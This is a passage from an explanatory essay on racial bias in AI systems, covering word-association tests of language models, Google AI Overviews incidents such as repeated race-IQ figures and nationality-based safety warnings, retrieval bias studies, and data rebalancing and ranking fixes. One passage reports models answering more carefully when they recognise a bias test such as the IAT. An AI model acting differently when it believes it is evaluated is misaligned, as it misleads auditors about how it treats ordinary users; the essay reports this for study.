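*StereoTales* provides less evidence about race because many of its clearest examples concern religion, income, gender or immigration. Its method also doesn't isolate which attribute is responsible for an association. For example, Le Jeune and colleagues think harmful associations with Christian characters in English arose because the models portrayed these characters as working-class Latin American immigrants.

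Telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations in their stories, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. When the models rated the harm of these associations, their ratings broadly followed people's (a correlation of 0.62), but they rated stereotypes about immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so models may be unreliable at rating the harm in their own stories.

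### Whether post-training hides stereotypes or removes them

Many researchers think post-training hides stereotypes without removing them. Bai and colleagues compare this to how societies have taught people to suppress open bigotry while subtler biases survive. These researchers are right only if a model learns the stereotype in pretraining, post-training makes the model less likely to state it openly, and the stereotype still affects the model's other answers about as much as before.

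The first two conditions are probably met. Pretraining text contains many stereotypes, and current models do very well on direct questions. The third is much harder to establish because it requires running the same indirect test on the same model before and after post-training. Törnberg tested only finished models, and so did Bai and colleagues in their main experiments. A 6-point gap in a finished model might have been 6 points before post-training, or post-training might have reduced it from 30.

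The contrast between names and dialect in hiring suggests that post-training corrects some kinds of bias and leaves others alone. Models seem to have learned to avoid certain kinds of statement about race, such as accusing a group of laziness, rather than to be cautious whenever race comes up. They don't seem to have the same caution about word lists or stories. Bai and colleagues' test uses the words "black" and "white", yet none of the models refused to do it. In the Dutch study, naming the ethnic groups and language varieties increased the bias, to nearly the maximum score in the larger models.

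Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models the Word Association Test on 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Their paper, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, provides evidence that some models can apply what they learned more widely.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
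| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Of the 15 stereotypes, reasoning weakened the link between race and guilt the most. Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content. "Cause", for example, is neutral in itself but often appears near words like "damage", so models associate it with unpleasant things. Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. The GPT and Claude models probably identified the social associations as stereotypes and avoided them.

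The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in some model families than in others. The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and the Llama model was only told to think step by step. The Claude result, however, comes from one model with reasoning switched on or off. There, post-training had both hidden the stereotype and taught the model an objection to it, which it mostly applied only when reasoning was on.

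A prompt given after the model has answered can sometimes have a similar effect. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT completed a word association test and, when asked whether it could be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in its answers. But when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses, it mostly failed to find the bias.

Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no stereotyped associations might be unable to detect stereotypes, so removing them all might not be desirable. Recognising a racist joke, for example, requires knowing which trait the joke attributes to which group. A word association test can't distinguish this knowledge from a tendency to act on it.

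### Whether the tests predict what models do

Psychologists have argued for years about how well association tests predict people's behaviour, and the evidence on language models is also mixed. Bai and colleagues tested this in language models by pairing each association test with a decision. In one decision task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive post.

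GPT-4's association scores predicted its decisions. A score higher by 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise an even chance to 73%. But Bai and colleagues put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4's word associations were part of the context for its decision, which may have made the two more consistent. They also designed the decisions to resemble the association tests, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less like real use. When they asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, GPT-4 showed less bias.

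Models may also respond more carefully when they recognise a famous bias test than they would to an ordinary user, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence of fair treatment elsewhere. In Lee and Lai's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned "IAT", the abbreviation for Implicit Association Test, 1,672 times.

Törnberg's dialect experiment is better evidence of how the models behave in use, because people already use them to label text. At the average gap of 9.1 percentage points, a content moderation system built on these models would label about 91 more of every 1,000 confrontational messages toxic if they were written in AAL. That estimate rests on 20 pairs of messages that Törnberg composed from a list of grammatical features. A test using messages written by AAL speakers would be more convincing.

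## AI answers written from search results

When a system searches the web and then writes an answer, a racial association can come from the pages, from the ranking that selected them, or from the model that summarises them. Google's AI Overviews, which appear as summaries at the top of its search results, are a prominent example of such a system.

### From a question to a summary

The system usually starts by rewriting the user's question as one or more search queries. It finds matching pages, ranks them, and takes short extracts from the highest-ranked ones. A language model then receives the extracts, the question and the company's instructions, and writes a summary with links. Separate safety checks may block the summary or add a warning. Companies publish few details, so outsiders know this general design better than the workings of any one product.

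The way a system rewrites a question into a search query can change what the answer is about. Suppose users ask whether a neighbourhood is nice to walk in, and the system searches for crime rates if the neighbourhood is mostly Black but for parks if it is mostly white. The answers will differ even if every later step is fair.

Retrieval brings reporting bias into AI answers. Newspapers cover crimes by immigrants, but people rarely write about ordinary encounters with them. The retrieved pages also vary in quality. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* describes a check of 2,100 citations in Google's AI answers, which found that 29% led to sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube.

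A model can also summarise a bad page accurately or misread a good one. Both happened after Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers*. Advice to eat a small rock every day came from a satirical article in The Onion. Another answer called Barack Obama a Muslim president and cited a chapter in an academic book. The Associated Press reported that the chapter only discussed the false theory. The same mistake could happen with a racial stereotype if an extract includes the claim but not the rebuttal.

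### National IQ figures

In October 2024, Wired reported that AI search tools from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity were repeating discredited research on race and intelligence. Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, had searched Google for the IQs of several countries. The AI Overviews gave 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone.

Hermansson recognised the numbers from the work of Richard Lynn, a psychologist who claimed that races differ in innate intelligence. Critics have shown that many of Lynn's national averages rest on small or unrepresentative samples. The figure for Sierra Leone is also absurd, because on the usual IQ scale it would put about 95% of the population below 70, a common threshold for diagnosing an intellectual disability.

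This case is unusually easy to trace because a figure as specific as 45.07 can be matched to its source. It also resembles a data void. Researchers who think such rankings are meaningless have little reason to publish competing ones, so a system that searches for a number will tend to find Lynn's. Google said the answers broke its policies and removed them. The problem lay partly in the model, which could have left the figure out if it had compared sources or checked whether the figure was plausible.

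### White and Black doctors

In late July 2026, people noticed that Google's AI Overview answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. Katie Miller, a former communications director to the US vice president, called the response "peak woke". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google replied that the Overview seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search" and that its Gemini chatbot didn't answer this way when asked directly.

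Google's explanation is plausible. Articles about wanting a Black doctor probably often concern Black patients who distrust the medical system, while articles about wanting a white doctor probably often concern patients who refuse treatment from staff who aren't white. Accurate summaries of the two sets would then differ even if the model were not biased for or against either group.

Different answers aren't necessarily wrong, since Black patients' history of poor treatment is arguably a relevant difference in Wang and colleagues' sense. But neither question states the patient's race, so a system that assumes it has changed the question. A user who asks only one of the questions can't see that the answer depends on this assumption.

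Comparing the AI Overview with the Gemini chatbot gives only limited evidence that the web pages caused the difference between their answers. The two may use different model versions, instructions and safety checks, and the chatbot can also search the web. Google would have to change only the pages to show that they caused the difference.

Even if websites did cause the answer, Google chose which pages to use and wrote it. Search Engine Roundtable found it funny that Google blamed websites while claiming copyright protection for its search results. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court had recently issued a preliminary injunction against Google after AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves, according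 to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. The court did not accept that this removed Google's liability. However, the linked articles in that case did not support the AI Overviews' claims, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when an AI Overview accurately summarises slanted pages.

### "I'm alone with a..."

A Reddit user noticed that AI Overviews treated some nationalities as a threat, and Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this for the technology site Futurism on 20 August, in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the AI Overview advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about an Indian. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, reports that for a Briton the AI Overview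 suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather.

Google replied on X the same day, saying it was working on improvements. It added that "these inconsistent warnings aren’t unique to any one group", as quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*.

On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches, one about an Italian and one about an Algerian. The AI Overview for the first recommended enjoying the Italian charm and trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. The answer about the Algerian gave police numbers as early as its second sentence, according to Saliou (2026) in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*. Hajdari reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* that by 26 August, HuffPost found the same prompts brought generic replies or requests for more context.

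The warnings had not disappeared in every language. On 26 and 27 August, the Italian fact-checking site Facta tested Google's AI Overviews with about 45 nationalities. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that the same warning appeared for a Moroccan, an Algerian, a Nigerian, a Palestinian and an Albanian. It included the general emergency number and a helpline for violence and stalking. For an Israeli, the answer was that nationality doesn't determine someone's character. When Facta repeated the test as a man alone with a woman, only the search about an Albanian produced a warning.

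Several results don't fit a simple ranking of groups. Hajdari notes that a search about a Haitian returned the answer that nationality "doesn't change the fact that you are simply with another person". Facta got warnings for "a white person" and "a Christian" but not for "a Black person" or "a Muslim". Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, found the reverse in English about a week earlier, with a warning for a Muslim but not for a Christian or a Hindu. Mitra, who researches search systems, points out that results can vary with the user, place and time, and Google may be sampling from several possible answers.

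According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. After Futurism contacted Google, the answers about nationalities became neutral, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning. Racial prejudice is unlikely to account for that result, so Google's explanation is probably at least partly true. The identical wording in Facta's five cases also suggests a stock safety message more than a summary of pages about five countries.

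But "alone" also appeared in the searches about Italians and Britons, so it can't explain why only some nationalities triggered the warning. A threshold might explain the difference. Suppose a safety check gives each search a risk score from 0 to 1 and triggers a warning at 0.50. If "alone with" brings the score to 0.46, a search naming a nationality that adds 0.02 will return conversation tips, while one naming a nationality that adds 0.05 will return a warning that mentions the police. A very small association between a nationality and risk would then produce a very different answer. Google hasn't published enough to show whether its system works this way.

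It is also hard to tell why an answer improved. Islam Channel reports that the AI Overview later described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal" and mentioned the controversy. Google may have changed the system, but by then a search for the phrase would also have found news articles criticising the original answer, and those articles alone could have led to the new one.

Google seems to have corrected some searches before others. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported similar differences between searches in Russian. When the search named a Belarusian, the AI Overview suggested ways to relax together. When it named an Avar, a member of an ethnic group from the North Caucasus, the Overview recommended going to a crowded place or seeking help. The answer about Uzbeks had changed in late September from a warning to remarks on hospitality.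 Life.ru receives funding from Russia's digital ministry and tested only a few groups, so its report is weak evidence of how common the problem still was.

### The same question to three chatbots

The French technology site Next put similar prompts to the standalone Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. Saliou found that all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities tested than about several African ones, to varying degrees. All three presented Roma people, for whom Next used the French word "gitans", as dangerous.

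Hajdari reports that only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement "I'm alone with an Algerian", while ChatGPT and Claude needed a direct question before they gave a comparable answer. A system that asks what the user wants avoids guessing whether the statement describes a date, a business meeting or an emergency.

These tests make it less likely that Google's search results alone caused the August answers. They are also consistent with *StereoTales*, in which models produced stereotypes without searching. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected that study with the Google episode. But three chatbots could share an association because they learned from similar text, or because they searched the web and found similar pages. The July case, in which Google said the chatbot didn't reproduce the answer, points more towards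 web pages as the cause.

### Separating the pages from the model

An engineer can find out which part of a system is responsible by changing the group in the question while keeping the pages fixed, then changing the pages while keeping the group fixed. The table gives invented figures for how often each combination produces a warning.

| Group named in the question | With the pages found for "Italian" | With the pages found for "Algerian" |
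|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5% | 25% |
| Algerian | 15% | 45% |

Users see only two of these combinations, the 5% for Italians and the 45% for Algerians. Starting from the Italian case, changing the pages first adds 20 percentage points, and then changing the question adds another 20. Changing the question first adds 10 points, and then changing the pages adds 30. The 40-point gap has no single correct division because the pages have a larger effect when the question names an Algerian. Averaging the two orders attributes 25 points to the pages and 15 to the way the system handles the group's name.

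The pages also name the group, so a model given a question about an Italian and extracts about Algerians may ignore the extracts. A better test would also replace "Algerian" with "Italian" in the extracts. If the warnings continued, the events described in the pages would be responsible, but if they stopped, the model would be treating the same events differently depending on who was involved. Running the test with the safety checks switched off would separate their effect from the model's.

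Each combination needs many trials. When Common Sense Media repeatedly asked one history question, AI Overviews gave materially different answers 43% of the time. If a system gives warnings in 30% of its answers regardless of nationality, searching once for each of two nationalities would still produce a warning for only one of them 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). People are more likely to share screenshots of those mismatches than of matching results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between warning rates of 20% and 30%, an auditor would need about 290 searches per nationality.

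Public evidence shows that Google's system gave very different answers to questions that differed only in the group named, and that testers in several countries found this independently. It doesn't show how often this happened or which groups fared worst overall. It also doesn't show how much query rewriting, retrieval, the model and the safety checks each contributed, because Google hasn't released its rewritten queries, the extracts or its filter scores. Outsiders could give Gemini identical extracts through its developer interface, but they couldn't be sure that it was using the same model and instructions as an AI Overview.

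### Whether retrieval makes answers more stereotyped

For *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala built their own search-grounded systems, which let them control every step. They gave several models collections of documents with different amounts of stereotyped content and tested them for racial, gender, age and religious bias, using the Bias Benchmark for QA in English, Japanese and Chinese. The models often amplified the bias in the documents, even when they showed little bias of their own.

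Removing biased documents may not be enough. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared uncleaned, partly cleaned and fully cleaned collections, and found that even the fully cleaned ones could lead to biased answers. One possible reason is that extra text makes a model more likely to choose an answer when it should say that it can't tell.

Parihar and Cheng reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026). Across more than 13 types of bias, they found that retrieved text reduced bias overall, perhaps because it gave the models something other than stereotypes to rely on. Telling the models to reason step by step increased bias, whereas Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced it in some models on word association tests.

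These results are compatible if the effect of retrieval depends on the documents it returns. Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied how stereotyped their documents were, and a model is likely to do worse with heavily stereotyped documents than with ordinary ones. If so, retrieval should help with questions that reliable pages answer well and do harm with questions like those about national IQ. But the studies mostly used test questions with a few fixed answers, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended advice such as Google's.

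*Mitigating Bias in RAG*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Springer and colleagues, comes closest to the test described above. They studied gender and political bias in six language models, using 120 versions of the embedding model that selects the documents, each with a different slant. The bias of the answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the embedding model, but some language models were more sensitive to it than others. If the same holds for race, two search engines that retrieve the same pages could still give answers with different amounts of bias.

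## The case for fixing the training data

Some researchers want developers to deal with racial associations before training begins, by changing what a model learns from. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's associations come mainly from its training data.
2. Later repairs leave these associations in place.
3. Developers can change the data at an acceptable cost.

Researchers tend to defend parts of this argument. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues argue that bias often comes from decisions about which data to keep (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, 2025). Vo, Dang and colleagues suggest that removing a model's most persistent biases may require changes before post-training (*Deep and shallow biases in language models*, 2026). Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues recommend training on balanced data from the start but don't think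 balancing is enough by itself (*CLIP the Bias*, 2024).

### Whether associations come mainly from the data

Ghate and colleagues gave 131 CLIP models 26 tests similar to WEAT, using words, pictures or both. The models differed in size and design and were trained on 26 datasets. When the researchers estimated each factor's effect separately, only the choice of dataset made a statistically significant difference. Effect sizes were about 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION's data than for those trained on CC12M, and about 0.61 higher than CC12M for models trained on data that a neural network had selected for quality. CC12M's makers replaced people's names in captions with "person", which may partly explain why models trained on it scored lower.

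This is good evidence that data matter, but it is less informative about race. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and the estimates combine all the tests. A dataset that strengthened every association, including the harmless ones, would therefore count as more biased. When the tests matched pictures of people with words, the average result for race was the opposite of the usual stereotype. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found that the data predicted much of the models' gender bias, but its results for race were inconclusive.

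Bias can also enter after pretraining. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compares CLIP alone with CLIP combined with each of three reward models. One of them, HPSv2.0, moved a score for gender bias among Black people from −0.12 to 0.73. Neither of the other two significantly changed the average across ethnic groups. Reward models also learn from data, namely people's choices between pictures, so this finding is compatible with the first premise, but it means that cleaning up the pretraining data wouldn't be enough.

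### Whether later repairs leave them in place

Vo and colleagues tested how consistently language models give the same arbitrary answers. They asked each question 30 times, then asked it again in 30 everyday scenarios. One version of the open model Olmo 3 always chose the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still chose it in 93% of the scenarios, which included decorating a birthday invitation. The researchers call this a deep bias. The same model's most common random number, 42, fell from 73% of direct answers to 13% in the scenarios, which makes it a shallow bias.

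The pretrained model had deep biases on 9.8% of 4,442 questions and shallow biases on 8.0%. After all the stages of post-training, it had deep biases on 12.6% and shallow biases on 38.9%. Post-training therefore added many shallow biases but few deep ones.

Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, because extra fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But there were fewer deep biases to begin with, and fine-tuning cut both kinds by just over 40% of their starting figures. Changes to the prompt are stronger evidence for the conclusion, since they cut deep biases by 15% and shallow ones by 23%. None of this research concerned race.

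In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked the model directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt and weapons, biased answers fell from 49.6% before post-training to 8.1% after. When the model had to match "black" and "white" with such words, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. On this task, 50% would mean no bias.

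This supports the second premise, since post-training didn't remove the association. It fits the first premise less well, because about two thirds of the final excess over 50% appeared after pretraining. Sun and colleagues think the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racist answers doesn't take effect. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate was only 38.5%. When the researchers altered a smaller model's internal activity so that it treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, so at least one later repair partly worked.

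Post-training can change a model's defaults too. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had Olmo 3 write about people with a given occupation and education. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. The second premise is therefore too strong. Developers still can't count on later training to weaken an association, because it can also strengthen the association or leave it unchanged.

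### Removing harmful material

The simplest change to the data is to delete the worst of it. A developer chooses a list of words or trains a classifier, scores each sentence or page, and deletes whatever scores above a limit. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven such filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They sorted people into "Western" and "post-colonial" and put African Americans in the second group. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

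| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's block list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Only the Hatebase list removed more mentions of post-colonial people among both men and women, and the differences were under half a percentage point. Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", which also occur in ordinary writing about history. The Wikipedia filter removed far more text but kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, so filtering for quality is a poor way to remove abuse.

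Counting named people doesn't measure what happens to a group's own speech. The main objection to filtering is that it deletes minority speech along with abuse, as Dodge and colleagues found with C4's block list and African American Language. A developer could reply that a better filter would make fewer such mistakes, or could keep toxic text and label it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of labelling that puts a note before each training text stating whether it is toxic, then later asks the model for non-toxic text. This method cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 out of 100 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another.

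Li and colleagues also object that a model may need to see abuse to learn to avoid it. They trained language models on C4 and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Making 4chan 10% of the data raised toxicity on prompts about 13 demographic groups from 41.4 to 49.5. But after post-training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, that model scored 27.5, while the model trained without 4chan scored 38.9. With supervised fine-tuning, adding 4chan lowered toxicity by less than 2 points. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a model that stops producing abuse can still associate a group with crime.

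Filtering seems to work best against specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of a model, but that filtering doesn't seem to protect against toxicity in the same way. A racial association is probably more like toxicity, because it can come from millions of captions that are individually harmless. A hate filter would not remove an ordinary news caption about an arrest, for example. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of their models' biases to a single training example.

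### Balancing groups and breaking links

Rebalancing changes how often each group appears in the training data. A developer sets a target share for each group, then drops some pictures of common groups or shows the model pictures of rare groups more often. This doesn't remove the association between a group and a trait, because if every picture of a group counts twice, so do the pictures with captions about crime.

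Breaking the link takes weights that depend on both the group and the trait. In the earlier example of 10,000 captioned pictures, group B appears in 10% of all pictures but in 30 of the 200 with a crime word, or 15%. Each type of picture gets the weight

weight = number expected if group and crime were unrelated / actual number

| Type of picture | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
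| Group B, crime word | 30 | 20 | 0.667 |
| Other people, crime word | 170 | 180 | 1.059 |
| Group B, no crime word | 970 | 980 | 1.010 |
| Other people, no crime word | 8,830 | 8,820 | 0.999 |

During training, each picture counts in proportion to its weight. Group B then makes up 20 of 200 crime captions, or 10%, which matches its unchanged share of the whole collection, so the relative change falls from +50% to zero. A developer who prefers to drop pictures can divide every weight by the largest one to get each picture's chance of being kept. About 9,440 of the 10,000 pictures would remain.

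Real collections have many groups and traits, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching, that looks for weights to satisfy many conditions at once. For every group and trait, it requires that

|average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ a small tolerance

where q is a picture's weight, s is 1 if the picture shows the group and 0 if it doesn't, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the picture has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. A second condition, without y, keeps the group's overall share on target. In the example, the unweighted total is 30 × 0.9 − 170 × 0.1 = 10. With the weights it is 20 × 0.9 − 180 × 0.1 = 0.

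Balancing the counts does not control what the pictures show. All 20 of group B's remaining crime pictures could be police mugshots, while the other 180 include detectives and judges. A developer could add "mugshot" as another trait to balance, but each added trait makes it harder to satisfy all the conditions at once. Balancing the seven racial groups in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* against each of its 63 crime words would already require 441 conditions. Some demeaning material, such as slurs, has to be removed by other means because it is unacceptable at any weight above zero.

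### What balancing achieved in trials

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion picture-caption pairs each, balancing perceived gender against occupations. They didn't test race. They measured representation bias, a model's tendency to favour one gender when a picture gives no evidence of either, and association bias, its tendency to link a gender with particular jobs.

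Balanced data reduced representation bias and had a large effect even when used for only the last tenth of training. Association bias was harder to reduce and changed gradually as a model spent more time on balanced data. In a further test, a model with a newer design saw photographs of one man and one woman and had to pick, for instance, the nurse. Balancing cut the largest gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. At least 70% of the gap remained in each case.

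One reason may be that a model can still learn links indirectly. It could associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and other captions link machines with men. The researchers therefore also balanced gender against related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced representation bias but worsened association bias, probably because the extra conditions competed with the original ones.

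Balancing removed about 10% of the examples but did little harm to the model's abilities. It made the first models better at recognizing images but worse at matching pictures with captions. The newer design, which learned from better-matched captions, improved slightly at both after balancing, and its accuracy on a standard recognition test rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a larger improvement in a later family of models. Representation bias fell from 35.5 in one of the original SigLIP models to 7.3 in its successor, which was trained on "de-biased data". In a smaller model it fell only from 35.6 to 19.4. The two generations also differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole drop.

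Balancing has therefore done more to correct defaults than to break associations between groups and traits. These trials didn't test whether balancing makes members of a racial group look less alike, or whether it weakens the association of Black or Middle Eastern people with crime.

### Adding material

A developer can also dilute an association without removing anything. In the example, adding 588 ordinary pictures of group B would raise its overall share to 15%, the same as its share of the crime captions. In LAION-400M, Middle Eastern people's share of crime captions is roughly three times their overall share, so dilution would require more than two new pictures of them for every existing one. The new pictures would also have to come from different sources.

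Training data could come from the communities concerned. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention that developers of the language model BLOOM held events where local researchers chose websites to collect. *AfriStereo* (2025) combines stereotypes collected from people in Africa with positive alternatives that a language model wrote. One alternative describes Fulani herders as "patient, resilient caretakers of the land". The alternatives are meant for future debiasing experiments, so there are no results yet. They are also generalisations about a group, and Corvi and colleagues' definition of a stereotype includes flattering ones.

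Counterfactual data augmentation, one of several existing methods described in *BiasEdit* (2025), changes the race or gender in training examples and retrains the model on the result. For example, a developer copies a sentence about a Black man's arrest and makes the man white in the copy. In the picture example, balancing the crime captions this way would take 100 new crime pictures of people outside group B, half as many again as the collection already has. Swapping also produces falsehoods when race is part of the facts, as in a history of slavery. Because captions seldom mention race, swapping words in them would miss most of what a model learns from the pictures.

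### Labels, access and consent

Balancing pictures by race requires someone to label the people in them by race. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used a classifier to label about 200 million people, with no information about how any of them identify. Because such labels are sensitive, the researchers share them and the classifier only on request, with people who accept their terms, and say the labels aren't for surveillance or profiling. A developer could reduce the risk of misuse by deleting the labels after calculating the weights, but that wouldn't make the labels more accurate. The classifier also marked more than half of the people "unclear", so a developer who used its labels would leave most people out of the balancing.

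Access is a more practical obstacle. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that rebalancing and fine-tuning require access to the training data or the model's parameters, and are often expensive. Users and outside researchers can't apply these methods to a closed model. Developers can reply that they train new models regularly and can use better data each time. That is reasonable for the long term, but some AI Overview warnings about nationalities disappeared within days, far sooner than new pretraining could have corrected them. A search engine also relies on live pages whose captions other people control.

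Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a developer had kept such a promise. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter data, and that several recent reports didn't mention filtering harmful content.

Finally, a community may not want a company to collect its material. Speakers of African American Language might reasonably object to supplying text for products that could imitate them, especially if they get nothing in return. Reweighting avoids new collection, but it relies on pictures that crawlers copied, mostly without the consent of the people in them. If someone takes a photo offline, LAION's link to it stops working, but models already trained on it don't change.

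A developer could ask for permission, pay contributors and let them set limits on use. This would answer much of the objection, but nobody can consent on behalf of a whole racial group, and a forum's owner didn't write its posts. A right to withdraw would have little effect on a finished model unless the developer agreed to retrain it. If many people declined, the data would still contain little from the group, and a developer who respects their choice would have to accept that.

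## The case for fixing the ranking

A company that runs a search engine or a recommender can leave its data and models alone and change only the order of the results. The reasoning in favour goes like this:

1. Most people look only at the top of a list.
2. Differences in relevance are rarely large enough to justify the resulting differences in attention.
3. A company can reorder results quickly, and can undo the change if it goes wrong.

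The safest claim in the case for fixing the ranking is that users mostly look at the top results. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, cite figures showing that more than 90% of Google's users don't go past the first page, and that the first three products on an Amazon page get 64% of the clicks.

Whether relevance justifies the gap in attention depends on the case. In Singh and Joachims's example of six job applicants, the men got 75% more exposure than the women per unit of relevance. Giving both groups the same average exposure made the ranking only 0.4% less useful to employers. But if the women's relevance had been between 0.01 and 0.03, the same rule would have made it about 22% less useful. The relevance scores may also be biased. In a small demonstration by the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, CLIP's scores for the word "competent" put a few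 photos in exact order of race and gender. A rule that relies on such scores will reproduce the association in the new ranking.

Reordering search results is probably quick to implement. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains that LinkedIn chose to adjust finished rankings because a separate final step works with any model and doesn't require engineers to rebuild the rest of the system. Removing the adjustment may not fully undo its effects, because people click on the reordered results and later models learn from those clicks. A company can also drop a correction as easily as it adopted it, and outsiders may not notice.

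### Three ways to reorder a list

One method guarantees each group a minimum share of every top section of the list. If a group's target share is p, the rule that Geyik and colleagues use requires that, for every k,

number from the group in the first k results ≥ p × k, rounded down

Geyik and colleagues also set a maximum, p × k rounded up. Their algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. They proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more, because several groups may need the same position at once. Most racial classifications have more than three categories, so a company would need another of their algorithms,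 which sometimes revises its earlier choices.

Suppose ten photos match a search for "lawyer". Seven show people from group A, three show people from group B, and the target for B is 30%. The rule then requires at least one B photo in the first four results, two in the first seven and three in the first ten.

| Position | Sorted by relevance | With the minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0.90 | A, 0.90 |
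| 2 | A, 0.89 | A, 0.89 |
| 3 | A, 0.88 | A, 0.88 |
| 4 | A, 0.87 | B, 0.83 |
| 5 | A, 0.86 | A, 0.87 |
| 6 | A, 0.85 | A, 0.86 |
| 7 | A, 0.84 | B, 0.82 |
| 8 | B, 0.83 | A, 0.85 |
| 9 | B, 0.82 | A, 0.84 |
| 10 | B, 0.81 | B, 0.81 |

The page shows the same ten photos, but slightly less relevant ones have moved up. If each photo's relevance is weighted by its exposure, the page's total falls from 3.935 to 3.930, or about 0.1%. The loss would have been 0.9% if the B photos had each been 0.20 less relevant, and it could be much larger if they had to come from further down the results and push better matches off the page. Group B's average exposure rises from 0.30 to 0.35, while group A's is still 0.50, so the rule narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

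Singh and Joachims aim at exposure directly. One of their constraints makes it proportional to relevance:

average exposure of A / average relevance of A = average exposure of B / average relevance of B

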